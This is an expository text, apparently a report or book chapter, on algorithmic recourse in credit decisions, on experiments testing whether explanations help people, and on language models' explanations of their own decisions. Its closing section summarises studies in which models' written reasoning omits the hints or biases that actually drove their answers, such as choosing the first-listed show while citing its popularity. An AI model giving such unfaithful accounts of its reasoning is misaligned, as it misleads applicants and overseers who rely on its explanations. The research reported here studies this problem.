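Recourse means actions a person can take that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out that a counterfactual explanation tells people what would have to be different to get a favourable decision, but not how to bring that about. Their paper, *Algorithmic Recourse*, treats an action as an intervention on the person's real circumstances and uses a structural causal model to predict what else will change as a result.

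### Working out what an action would do

Suppose the applicant wants to know how large a raise she needs. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Write a structural causal model of her circumstances. Here, savings = 0.2 × income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects savings. Nothing in the model affects income or debt.
2. Infer her unobserved terms from her data, a step called abduction. She has savings of 5 and an income of 40, so u = 5 − 8 = −3.
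3. Impose the action. A raise of r replaces the equation for income with "income = 40 + r" and leaves the equation for savings alone.
4. Compute the consequences. Her savings become 0.2 × (40 + r) − 3, or 5 + 0.2r, and her score becomes 15 + 0.7r.
5. Choose the cheapest action that succeeds. A raise succeeds if 15 + 0.7r is at least 20, so she needs about 7.1.

Steps 2 to 4 are Pearl's standard method for computing counterfactuals. The nearest-input method gave 10 instead of 7.1 because it held her savings at 5, but in this model they rise to about 6.4.

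The causal model can also affect which action looks like the smallest change. Measured against how much each input varies among the lender's customers, the raise she needs falls from 1 unit to 0.71. The second lender, whose customers' savings vary more, would have told her to save more, a change of 0.83 units. If the same equation holds for its customers, it should now recommend a raise too.

In Karimi and colleagues' example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times her bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. If only one of these changed, she would need either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But if people save 30% of their salaries, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to her balance, which is enough for approval.

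They also compared the two approaches on German credit records, using 50 people whom a model had rated as bad risks. Actions taken directly from counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years. Under the causal method, he could apply a year later for $800 less credit, which would also shorten his repayment period. These differences are somewhat hypothetical, since the researchers fitted the causal equations to the credit records and then treated the equations as true.

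Actions taken from a counterfactual can also fail outright. Karimi and colleagues prove that such actions are generally guaranteed to work only if the inputs the person acts on don't affect any others. Suppose the applicant needs a car for a better-paid job and buys one on credit for 8 thousand. If her income rises by 10, her savings rise by 2 and her debt by 8, so she scores only 18.

Causal advice can fail when the estimated effect doesn't fit the applicant. The 0.2 may describe the average borrower, while this applicant spends her whole raise on childcare. A raise of 7.1 would then bring her score only to about 18.6, which is too low, though a raise of 10 would have been enough. The recommended raise is smaller partly because the causal calculation removes a margin of safety.

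### Describing the action correctly

The model above has no equation for where the money for a debt repayment comes from. If someone enters a debt of 15, the model leaves the applicant's savings at 5 and predicts a score of 17.5 instead of 12.5. The lender would have to describe the repayment as one action that changes both debt and savings. Karimi and colleagues recognise that many real actions change more than one input, but their method assumes that each action directly changes only one.

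Someone also has to decide whether an action overrides the usual causes of a variable or adds to them. Suppose the applicant's parents give her 2 thousand. If the model fixes her savings at 7 whatever she earns, she also needs a raise of 6. If the gift comes on top of what she saves from her income, a raise of about 4.3 is enough. Adding is more realistic here, because people don't usually stop saving when they receive a gift. But a farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse overrides the effect of altitude on temperature.

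### Refusals that no action can reverse

For some applicants, the search for the easiest successful action finds nothing. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, had earlier built a test for whether such an action exists, for models that add up weighted inputs. For each input, an analyst lists the changes a person could make. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and cannot choose their age. An integer program, which optimises over whole-number choices, then finds the easiest combination of changes that brings approval or proves that none exists. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The proof is valuable because an ordinary search for counterfactuals may miss a successful change that does exist.

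If income could rise without limit, everyone would have recourse under the loan rule, since enough income makes up for anything else. But this recourse is of little use to someone who would have to raise their income from $50,000 a year to $1 million. Under a scorecard, some applicants can have no recourse at all. Suppose a scorecard gives 2 points for a savings account, 2 for a steady job and 3 for never having defaulted, and the lender requires 5. Someone who has defaulted can get at most 4 points, so nothing they do will qualify them for the loan.

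Ustun and colleagues found a similar problem in models fitted to the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Their fitting method drops more inputs from the model as a penalty increases. Everyone had recourse when the penalty was small, but some people had none when it was larger, because the model no longer used inputs that they could change but still used whether they had ever defaulted. Among those with recourse, the median person had to move some input by at least 39 percentiles, up from 20. The models' accuracy barely changed.

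A shorter model is easier to follow by hand, but it may leave people with fewer ways to get approved. Ustun and colleagues don't claim that this always happens, and they suggest a simple remedy: record only recent defaults. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) extends the test from single applicants to whole regions of possible applicants. Before deploying a model, a lender could use this test to look for people the model would never approve.

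Ustun and colleagues' test ignores the effects of one input on another, so its proof that a person has no recourse covers only direct changes to the inputs. For example, an analyst might mark an external credit score as fixed because nobody can set it directly. The test could then report that someone has no recourse even though she could raise that score by paying her bills on time.

### Keeping the laws and changing the starting conditions

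Some people who question a lender's refusal want to know what would have been different about them if the lender had approved them, and are not planning to act on the answer. An intervention may be the wrong way to answer their question.

The weather station at 1,000 metres averages 7 degrees. Suppose it had averaged 12. An intervention, such as putting a heater beside the thermometer, could produce that reading without changing the altitude. But one could also reason that such a warm station would probably have been lower down, at about 500 metres. This is called backtracking, and *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives it a general mathematical form. Backtracking keeps all the causal laws and changes the starting conditions, meaning the model's unexplained terms, whereas an intervention keeps those conditions and overrides one of the laws.

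Suppose the loan applicant's savings had been 10. An intervention puts 5 thousand into her account and leaves her income at 40. Under backtracking, savings must still equal 0.2 × income + u, so her income or u must have been different. If u stays at −3, her income would have been 65. If her income stays at 40, u would have been 2. Both could also have been different, by amounts that depend on how readily each could have differed. If a difference of 10 in income counts the same as a difference of 2 in u, and the analyst minimises the sum of the squared differences, the nearest possibility is an income of 52.5 and a u of −0.5. Someone has to choose these weights, just as someone has to choose a distance for the nearest-input method.

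Von Kügelgen and colleagues think interventions are the right tool for recourse, but that backtracking may be better for understanding, diagnosing or contesting a decision. For instance, someone who suspects an error in her file may want to see a realistic version of it that would have been approved, with an income and savings that fit together. Backtracking also avoids imagined interventions on race or sex, which some researchers consider meaningless. People seem to reason in both ways. In experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, participants tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined change, but mostly didn't when asked about its effects.

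Backtracking also requires less causal knowledge, because models that disagree about which variable causes which can still give the same answers. For the same reason, it can't show which actions would help the applicant. Savings of 10 may be associated with an income of 52.5, but saving more wouldn't increase her income.

de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, object that unrestricted backtracking is too permissive. It can alter conditions that have nothing to do with the question, or ones that should stay fixed, such as age. They let the analyst choose which conditions may differ. If only u may differ, savings of 10 require a u of 2. If only the applicant's debt may differ, there is no answer, because debt doesn't affect savings in this model.

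### When nobody knows the true causal model

The main objection to causal recourse is that somebody has to supply the equations, and lenders rarely know the true ones. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that without the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action will work, regardless of the amount or type of data. The exception is an action that changes only inputs that affect no other inputs.

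Even a randomised trial isn't enough, because it doesn't show what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose half the people who take a budgeting course end up with enough savings, and so do half of those who don't take it. The course may make no difference to anyone, or it may help everyone who would have failed without it and harm everyone who would have succeeded. The trial's results are the same either way, but an applicant who is short of savings should take the course only in the second case.

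Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues offer two weaker substitutes for lenders that know which variables affect which (the causal graph) but not the equations. The first considers many possible equations and recommends an action only if the model's average output clears the approval line by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. For example, if people might save between 0.1 and 0.3 of each extra thousand, a cautious lender could recommend a raise of 8.3, which is enough even at 0.1. The second assumes nothing about the form of the equations and estimates an action's average effect on people similar to the applicant, though the applicant may respond differently. In tests on artificial and partly artificial loan data, methods that relied on a single best guess often recommended actions that failed or required larger changes than necessary.

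The causal graph is often uncertain too. Records may show that people with more savings have less debt, but not whether savings keep people out of debt or debt stops them from saving. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott et al., 2026) describes a mortgage applicant for whom the easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because it doesn't depend on which one affects the other.

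Li and colleagues prove that sometimes no permitted action works under every causal graph. For example, suppose a lender looks only at savings and the applicant can change only her debt. Reducing her debt will help if debt holds her savings down, but it won't raise her savings if savings determine debt.

A lender could settle for actions that work under most of the graphs, but this can backfire. Li and colleagues simulated 1,000 refused applicants, each described by 20 linked features, with 20 possible graphs:

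| Requirement | Applicants offered an action | Actions that really worked |
|---|---|---|
| Success under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| Success under at least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

Relaxing the requirement raised the number of people who received useless advice from 90 to 252. All 436 actions passed a further check against the fitted models, so the lender would have had no warning. The true graph could be one of the four graphs under which the method allows actions to fail.

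The trade-off was better in a simulated loan problem where applicants couldn't change their savings directly. With eight candidate graphs, only 19 of 1,000 applicants had an action that passed under all of them. Requiring success under only half the graphs raised that number to 202, and more of the actions actually worked. When applicants could change their savings directly, over 92% got advice even when actions had to pass under every graph, and nearly all of it worked.

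These methods assume that the true graph is among the candidates and that no hidden factor affects two of the inputs. Li and colleagues could count the successes only because they had written the simulations.

The results are a strong argument against a legal duty to guarantee that recommended actions will work. But a lender with no credible causal model can still truthfully say, "A raise of 10 will be enough if your savings don't fall and your debt doesn't rise." The applicant usually knows better than the lender whether those conditions will hold.

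### Advice that expires when the model changes

Ustun and colleagues define recourse for a fixed model, but lenders refit their models to new data. Suppose the applicant spends two years building her savings up to 10, while the lender refits its rule and lowers the weight on savings from 1 to 0.8. She now scores 18, and the lender refuses her again. She would have needed savings of 12.5. To allow for retraining, the lender would therefore have to recommend a larger change, and it is hard to know in advance how large a change would be enough.

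Li and colleagues cite several methods for finding advice that still works after the model is retrained. These methods generally change the inputs directly and use no causal model, so they protect people against changes in the decision rule but not against mistakes about how following the advice will affect their finances.

The lender could protect applicants more simply by honouring its advice for a stated period. If the applicant reached savings of 10 within two years, with her income and debt unchanged, she would get the loan even if the new rule would reject her. The lender would then bear the risk of its own retraining, because it would sometimes have to lend to people its new model rates as bad risks, including some who had raised their scores without becoming more likely to repay. It would probably give more cautious advice as a result.

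### Unequal costs between groups

Even when everyone has recourse, it can require much larger changes from some groups than from others. Ustun and colleagues trained one model to predict financial distress from the records of 112,500 people, and another from the same records without the 14,380 people under 35. They set both cut-offs so that 10% of people would get the favourable outcome. The median young adult could reach that outcome under the first model without moving any input by more than 14 percentiles, but had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles under the second. The second model is plausible because young adults often lack the credit history to get loans and so are scarce in lenders' records.

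Recourse can be harder for one group than another even when the model leaves out the protected characteristic. Ustun and colleagues fitted a model to German credit records without using sex, and the difficulty of recourse still differed between men and women with similar predicted risks and the same actual outcomes.

Two people with identical data may need raises of different sizes. Suppose another applicant has the same income, savings and debt as the first, but belongs to a group that faces higher rents and saves only 0.05 of each extra thousand. She needs a raise of about 9.1, while the first applicant needs 7.1. The nearest-input method gives 10 for both. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) uses causal recourse to measure how much effort each person would need. Measuring this requires a full set of causal equations and no hidden common causes, so lenders can rarely be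 sure of the results.

In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) want similar people to get similar advice, and protected groups to get equally effective advice and equally varied options. They cite research in which minor changes to the data led to recourse costs up to 20 times higher for marginalised groups.

However, fairer advice can't make up for an unfair model. A lender could make its advice equally hard for both groups to follow by recommending needlessly hard changes to the group that could get a loan more easily, but this would help nobody. If the inequality comes from the model, as it did when the training records left out young adults, the lender has to fix the model.

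## Testing whether explanations help people predict and correct a system

A lender can check the advice in a letter by rerunning its model, but only an experiment with people can show whether the letter helps its readers. Many such experiments ask people to predict what the system will do. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two versions of this test in 2017.

### Two tests and a baseline

In forward simulation, people see a new input and predict the system's output. For the loan rule, they might see an application with an income of 50, savings of 4 and a debt of 10, and say whether the lender would approve it. (It scores 24, so the lender would.)

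In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, its output and an altered version of the input, then predict the output for the altered version. A researcher might show them the refused applicant's file and ask what would happen if her debt were 12. She would score 19, so the lender would still refuse her. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to test explanations of language models.

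The value of an explanation is the improvement it brings:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose people who have read an explanation predict 80% of a lender's decisions correctly. If the lender approves 80% of applications, these people could have done as well by answering "approved" every time. Common sense also helps, since most people would guess that heavy debt counts against an applicant. If participants were already right 75% of the time without the explanation, it added only five percentage points.

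According to Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, no earlier study had isolated the effect of explanations in this way. Some had asked people to predict the model's output on the same cases that the explanations covered, but a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which reveals the answer. People can also predict an accurate model's output by working out the true answer themselves, since the two usually match. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and ran the forward test on another, chosen so that the model was wrong in half of them.

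### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. In the first, each person had a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them.

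People who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw none.

Being able to predict the model didn't lead to better estimates. People with the clear two-input model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs. Yet on ordinary apartments, they would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's prediction.

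The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth.

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it returned for people who received no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who saw a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload led people who were busy reading weights to overlook the strange apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could predict the model had also just written down a price that was too high, which may have influenced their own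 estimate.

The harm therefore seems to depend on how people use the model. A bank could have its loan officers write down their own assessment before they see the score. The weights helped the researchers themselves work out which apartments the model would get badly wrong. The doctors and researchers who found the asthma problem in the pneumonia model also had time to study it, which a loan officer with a pile of applications may not have.

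### Five methods compared

Hase and Bansal tested explanations on 32 students, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The explanations covered models that judged whether a movie review was positive and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, the students saw:

- Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction will very probably stay the same;
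- a "decision boundary" method, which changes the case step by step until the prediction flips;
- a "prototype" method, which shows the known case that the model treats as most similar;
- a combination of all four.

In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted the model's outputs for new cases, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the outputs for the new cases a second time. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

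| Method | Text | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Before they saw any explanations, the students were right 63% of the time on text and 71% on tables. Only LIME's gain on tables and the prototype method's gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 comparisons, we would expect one to reach that level by luck even if no method worked. But most margins of error were around ten points, so the study doesn't rule out that the other methods help.

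A true explanation may not help people predict what a system will do. Anchor attributed a positive prediction for a film review to the word "bittersweet". The students had to predict the system's output when that word was changed to "teary". The explanation gave no information about reviews without "bittersweet", so the students couldn't use it to work out that the prediction would turn negative, and Anchor didn't improve their answers.

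The students also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The combination had the second-highest rating on tabular data but improved the students' accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. A lender therefore can't use customers' opinions of how clear its letters are to show that the letters work.

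### Rules, weights and ranges

Larger studies have since compared particular forms of explanation. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify either wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Some people got a small decision tree that imitated the network, some got a list of weights, and some got a mixture. The imitations agreed with the network in 90% of the test cases, so someone who applied one perfectly would have scored 90%.

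When people could see the tree, they correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases. When it was hidden, they correctly predicted 63.9% of each. They had already seen the tree on other trials, so the difference measures the benefit of having it in view, not the full simulatability gain. For people given weights instead, hiding them made no significant difference, perhaps because weights are easier to remember. On the wine cases, these people correctly predicted 72.3% from memory, compared with 63.9% for people who had learned the tree.

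The counterfactual task was harder. People had to find the smallest change to one measurement that would flip the network's output. This resembles what a refused applicant wants to know. On wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. On mushrooms, the form of explanation made no significant difference.

These results probably overstate how much the explanations help, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check. If the people who passed gained ten points from an explanation and the others gained nothing, the average gain across everyone would be about five points.

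Counterfactual explanations have had less testing with people. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing a method to generate them included any user evaluation. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help and randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions: no explanation, scores for how much each feature mattered, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges. For the loan applicant, the last two would be like "savings of 10" and "savings of 10 or more".

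When people saw the AI's prediction as well, only those with ranges estimated the true price significantly better than people with no explanation. They were also more willing to let the AI decide for them. However, the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, so this is weak evidence that ranges are better than exact values. In the next task, people predicted the AI's output for new houses without an explanation in view, and no group did significantly better than any other.

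So the ranges seem to have helped people use a prediction they could see, without teaching them how the AI would treat other houses. This gives some support to explanation cards, which also tell people how far a piece of advice holds. But an applicant planning a year ahead has to anticipate a decision the lender hasn't made yet, and no explanation helped with that task.

### Doctors

Experiments with doctors usually measure the final diagnosis. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their accuracy, averaged over the two categories, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis with each image and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation that named the suspicious features and marked where they were. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse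 and 22 stayed the same. But they always saw the explanations on their second pass through the same images, so some of the small improvement may have come from taking a second look.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another study that used a fixed order, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a map also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced the AI. The increase from adding the map wasn't statistically significant.

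*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. The study randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different kind of output from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

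Some of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when Spitzer and colleagues used a statistical model to control for whether the advice was right. But it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every group. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made a larger difference.

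They conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct the AI's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. When the diagnosis and the accompanying text were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% if they saw almost no explanation. Those who saw a list of five suggestions followed the first one 80% of the time. GPT-4 didn't make its mistakes on the same cases in each group, so these rates aren't strictly comparable.

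Supporting evidence can make both good and bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. If the citations caused these differences, they improve accuracy only when cases where the physician is wrong and the advice is right are at least a third more common than cases where the physician is right and the advice is wrong. That was probably true here, since the physicians' changes for the better outnumbered their changes for the worse by nearly five to one, but a less accurate model with equally good citations could do harm.

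### Loan officers

Lenders can improve their officers' decisions without changing any explanation. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment at Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations.

Some people avoid explanations even when they are available. Chan (2025), in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, registered a study in which participants acted as loan officers and helped a private American lender allocate real loans of $10,000. Some participants' pay depended on whether the borrowers repaid. *Preference for Explainable AI* reports that people who learned from an explanation that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation. But those with money at stake asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the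 explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations contained only financial information or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden.

This suggests that people avoided explanations because they might learn something that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable. If a bank only makes explanations available to its staff, few of them may read them. In a second experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate.

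Explanations can be designed to make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations based on formal definitions of fairness. The paper found that the explanations made the decisions fairer, though the sample was small.

### Fluent narratives about attribution scores

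Many people find a list of SHAP values hard to read, so developers now use language models to turn the values into a few sentences. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats a text's usefulness to its readers as separate from its faithfulness and plausibility.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether narratives that score well for plausibility are also useful. A model predicted a household's weekly electricity consumption, and the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives from the SHAP values for each prediction. The same two language models, rather than people, then read the narratives and made all 2,730 judgements, standing in for non-experts.

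In four of the five experiments, the narratives brought no significant improvement. In one, readers judged the size of each prediction's error by choosing from four categories. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data, the SHAP values and the model's past performance, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. In a counterfactual test, accuracy was 53.3% without narratives and 57.9% with them. That difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

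One experiment also included narratives written about the wrong week. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The two kinds of narrative didn't differ significantly in confidence or accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. But the increase was small, and for the wrong narratives it fell just short of statistical significance.

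In the fifth and most worrying experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the inputs, for instance by making consumption in cold weeks look unusually low, and asked the readers whether each prediction was reliable. The readers flagged 30% of the corrupted cases without a narrative but only 15% with one. The narratives described the SHAP values faithfully, but those values came from false data. A faithful and plausible explanation can therefore make it harder to notice that something is wrong. A letter saying that the applicant's debt of 20 counted against her would accurately describe the lender's calculation even if she owed only 10.

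Lukassen and colleagues think the problem may be worse with human readers, because fluent writing may influence them more easily. That is a guess, and the study is not evidence about how people react.

### Language models in place of human subjects

Researchers use programs in place of human readers because experiments with people are slow and expensive. The practice predates chatbots. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to make predictions from explanations and compared it with human subjects, including those in Hase and Bansal's study. The program did better with explanations that helped people than with those that didn't.

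Language models need no such training. In ConSim, a procedure introduced in 2025, a language model reads examples of another model's predictions, usually with explanations, and then predicts that model's output for new texts. The explanation method that leads to the best predictions ranks highest. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, replicated the procedure with more kinds of explanation and more language models. They found the same broad ranking of methods, but also two ways it can mislead.

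First, the simulator can solve the task itself. A language model can sort short biographies by profession, for example, without knowing anything about the model it is predicting. On several datasets, simulators predicted that model's answers correctly more than 70% of the time, given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. The model was wrong in half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, a simulator also had to make at least 40% of the model's errors.

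This leaves explanations little room to improve predictions. With three of the four language models, explanations improved the predictions only slightly, and with the fourth they didn't help. Good and bad explanations could also score the same. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method gave teeth and dental degrees as signs that someone was a dentist, while another gave professors and scholarship as signs that someone wasn't. Both scored 71.2% on average. Poché and colleagues don't claim to prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. Explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

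To fix this, ConSim replaces the category names with "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn from the examples. This creates the second problem, because an explanation can reveal which name belongs to which class. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only names the predicted category, such as "surgeon", and it beat every genuine method despite containing no information about how the model decides. A test of the lender's letters could go wrong in the same way. If the researcher replaced "approved" and "refused" with A and B, a letter that revealed that A means "approved" would score well, because the simulator could then guess the decisions from what it already knows about lending.

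Poché and colleagues recommend using several language models, adding more cases in which the explained model is wrong, and always comparing the results with those for an empty explanation, as they did. These precautions would make the rankings more reliable, but a language model still wouldn't read an explanation the way a person refused a loan would.

Rawshan and colleagues instead built a simulator with human limitations, which forgets thresholds and prefers quick strategies to slow ones. Its accuracy was within about two percentage points of people's accuracy in the forward task, and within about five and a half in the counterfactual task. But the team had adjusted the simulator to each participant's answers, so it still depended on an experiment with people.

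### Choosing the outcome a law should test

Success at predicting a system, contesting its decisions or making good decisions with its help doesn't guarantee success at the other two. The clear apartment model made people better at predicting its output but worse at catching its largest mistake. A law that requires "meaningful" or "clear" explanations should therefore specify which of these outcomes the explanations must support. Otherwise, a lender could choose whichever test its letters happen to pass.

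The right test of an explanation meant to help people plan is whether they can use it to predict the system's decisions. A regulator could give ordinary people a lender's published criteria and ask which of two changes would help an applicant more. The test should include people who would fail a comprehension check, because they also apply for loans.

Explanations under the GDPR need a different test, because the Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on people's need to contest decisions. An applicant who can predict the lender's rule perfectly will still miss a mistake in her file if the letter doesn't show her the data. The United Kingdom's financial regulator, the FCA, used a more suitable measure in an online experiment on credit decisions. It tested whether people could identify errors caused by incorrect data or by flaws in the algorithm's logic, and compared four kinds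 of explanation. A lender could test its own letters by planting both kinds of error and counting how many people find them. It would also have to count false alarms, because people who suspected every decision would catch all the errors.

If loan officers make the final decision, the test should measure their decisions and report separately how often they follow the system when it is right and how often they overrule it when it is wrong, because overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose a system is right about 80% of applications and officers working alone are right about 70%. An explanation that persuaded the officers to accept every recommendation would raise their accuracy by ten percentage points, even though they would never catch one of the system's errors.

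## Explanations written by language models about their own decisions

A language model can write a persuasive explanation for any decision, right or wrong. Suppose a lender gives a language model the refused applicant's file and asks whether to approve the loan. The model answers "refuse", and when the lender asks why, it writes that a debt of 20 thousand is too high for someone with an income of 40 thousand. The debt may not have affected the decision, even though the explanation sounds reasonable. The model may have refused because of her address and mentioned debt because refusal letters usually do.

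LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches all rerun the system on altered applications, so their results depend on what the system does. When a language model explains its own decision, it only generates more text, without testing any altered applications. If the explanation for refusing a loan is the applicant's debt, the lender would have to remove the debt from the file and run the model again to check it. If the model still refused, but approved the original file with a different address, the explanation was wrong.

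The Dutch data protection authority sees language models spreading through workplace software, according to *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a workshop notice from the privacy conference CPDP. Their explanations matter in hiring, where the models' choices can vary with a candidate's gender, race or disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

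*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that the direction of bias changes between model generations. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured white applicants by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Neither study tested the models' explanations. But most rejected candidates have some ordinary weakness, and a model could cite it whether or not it caused the rejection.

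### Reasoning that leaves out the reason

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that this reasoning can be unfaithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes how they biased the prompts, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. These changes influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't reflect them.

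In the same year, Lanham and colleagues tested whether models use the reasoning they write. They looked at what happened to the answer when they:

- asked for it without any reasoning;
- inserted a mistake into the reasoning;
- paraphrased the reasoning;
- replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler.

If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into its written reasoning or replace the reasoning with filler, it probably didn't need the reasoning. The reasoning may still be true, just as a loan officer who decides at a glance may write down the true grounds afterwards. Even if the answer changes, the reasoning may be incomplete. An applicant's address could influence which of her weaknesses the model writes about, and those could then determine the answer, even if the model never mentions the address.

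*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model may need written steps for a long calculation, but it can probably accept or reject an application without any, so this finding gives applicants little assurance that the reasoning behind a decision is faithful. The paper also cites a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

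Since 2025, researchers have repeated the hint tests on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which such models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Chua and Evans found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that their study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

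In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found unfaithful reasoning without planting any hints. They gave a small reasoning model a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two and write a story about them. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and in its reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. A model with the same bias could favour whichever job candidate was listed first and attribute the choice to that person's merits.

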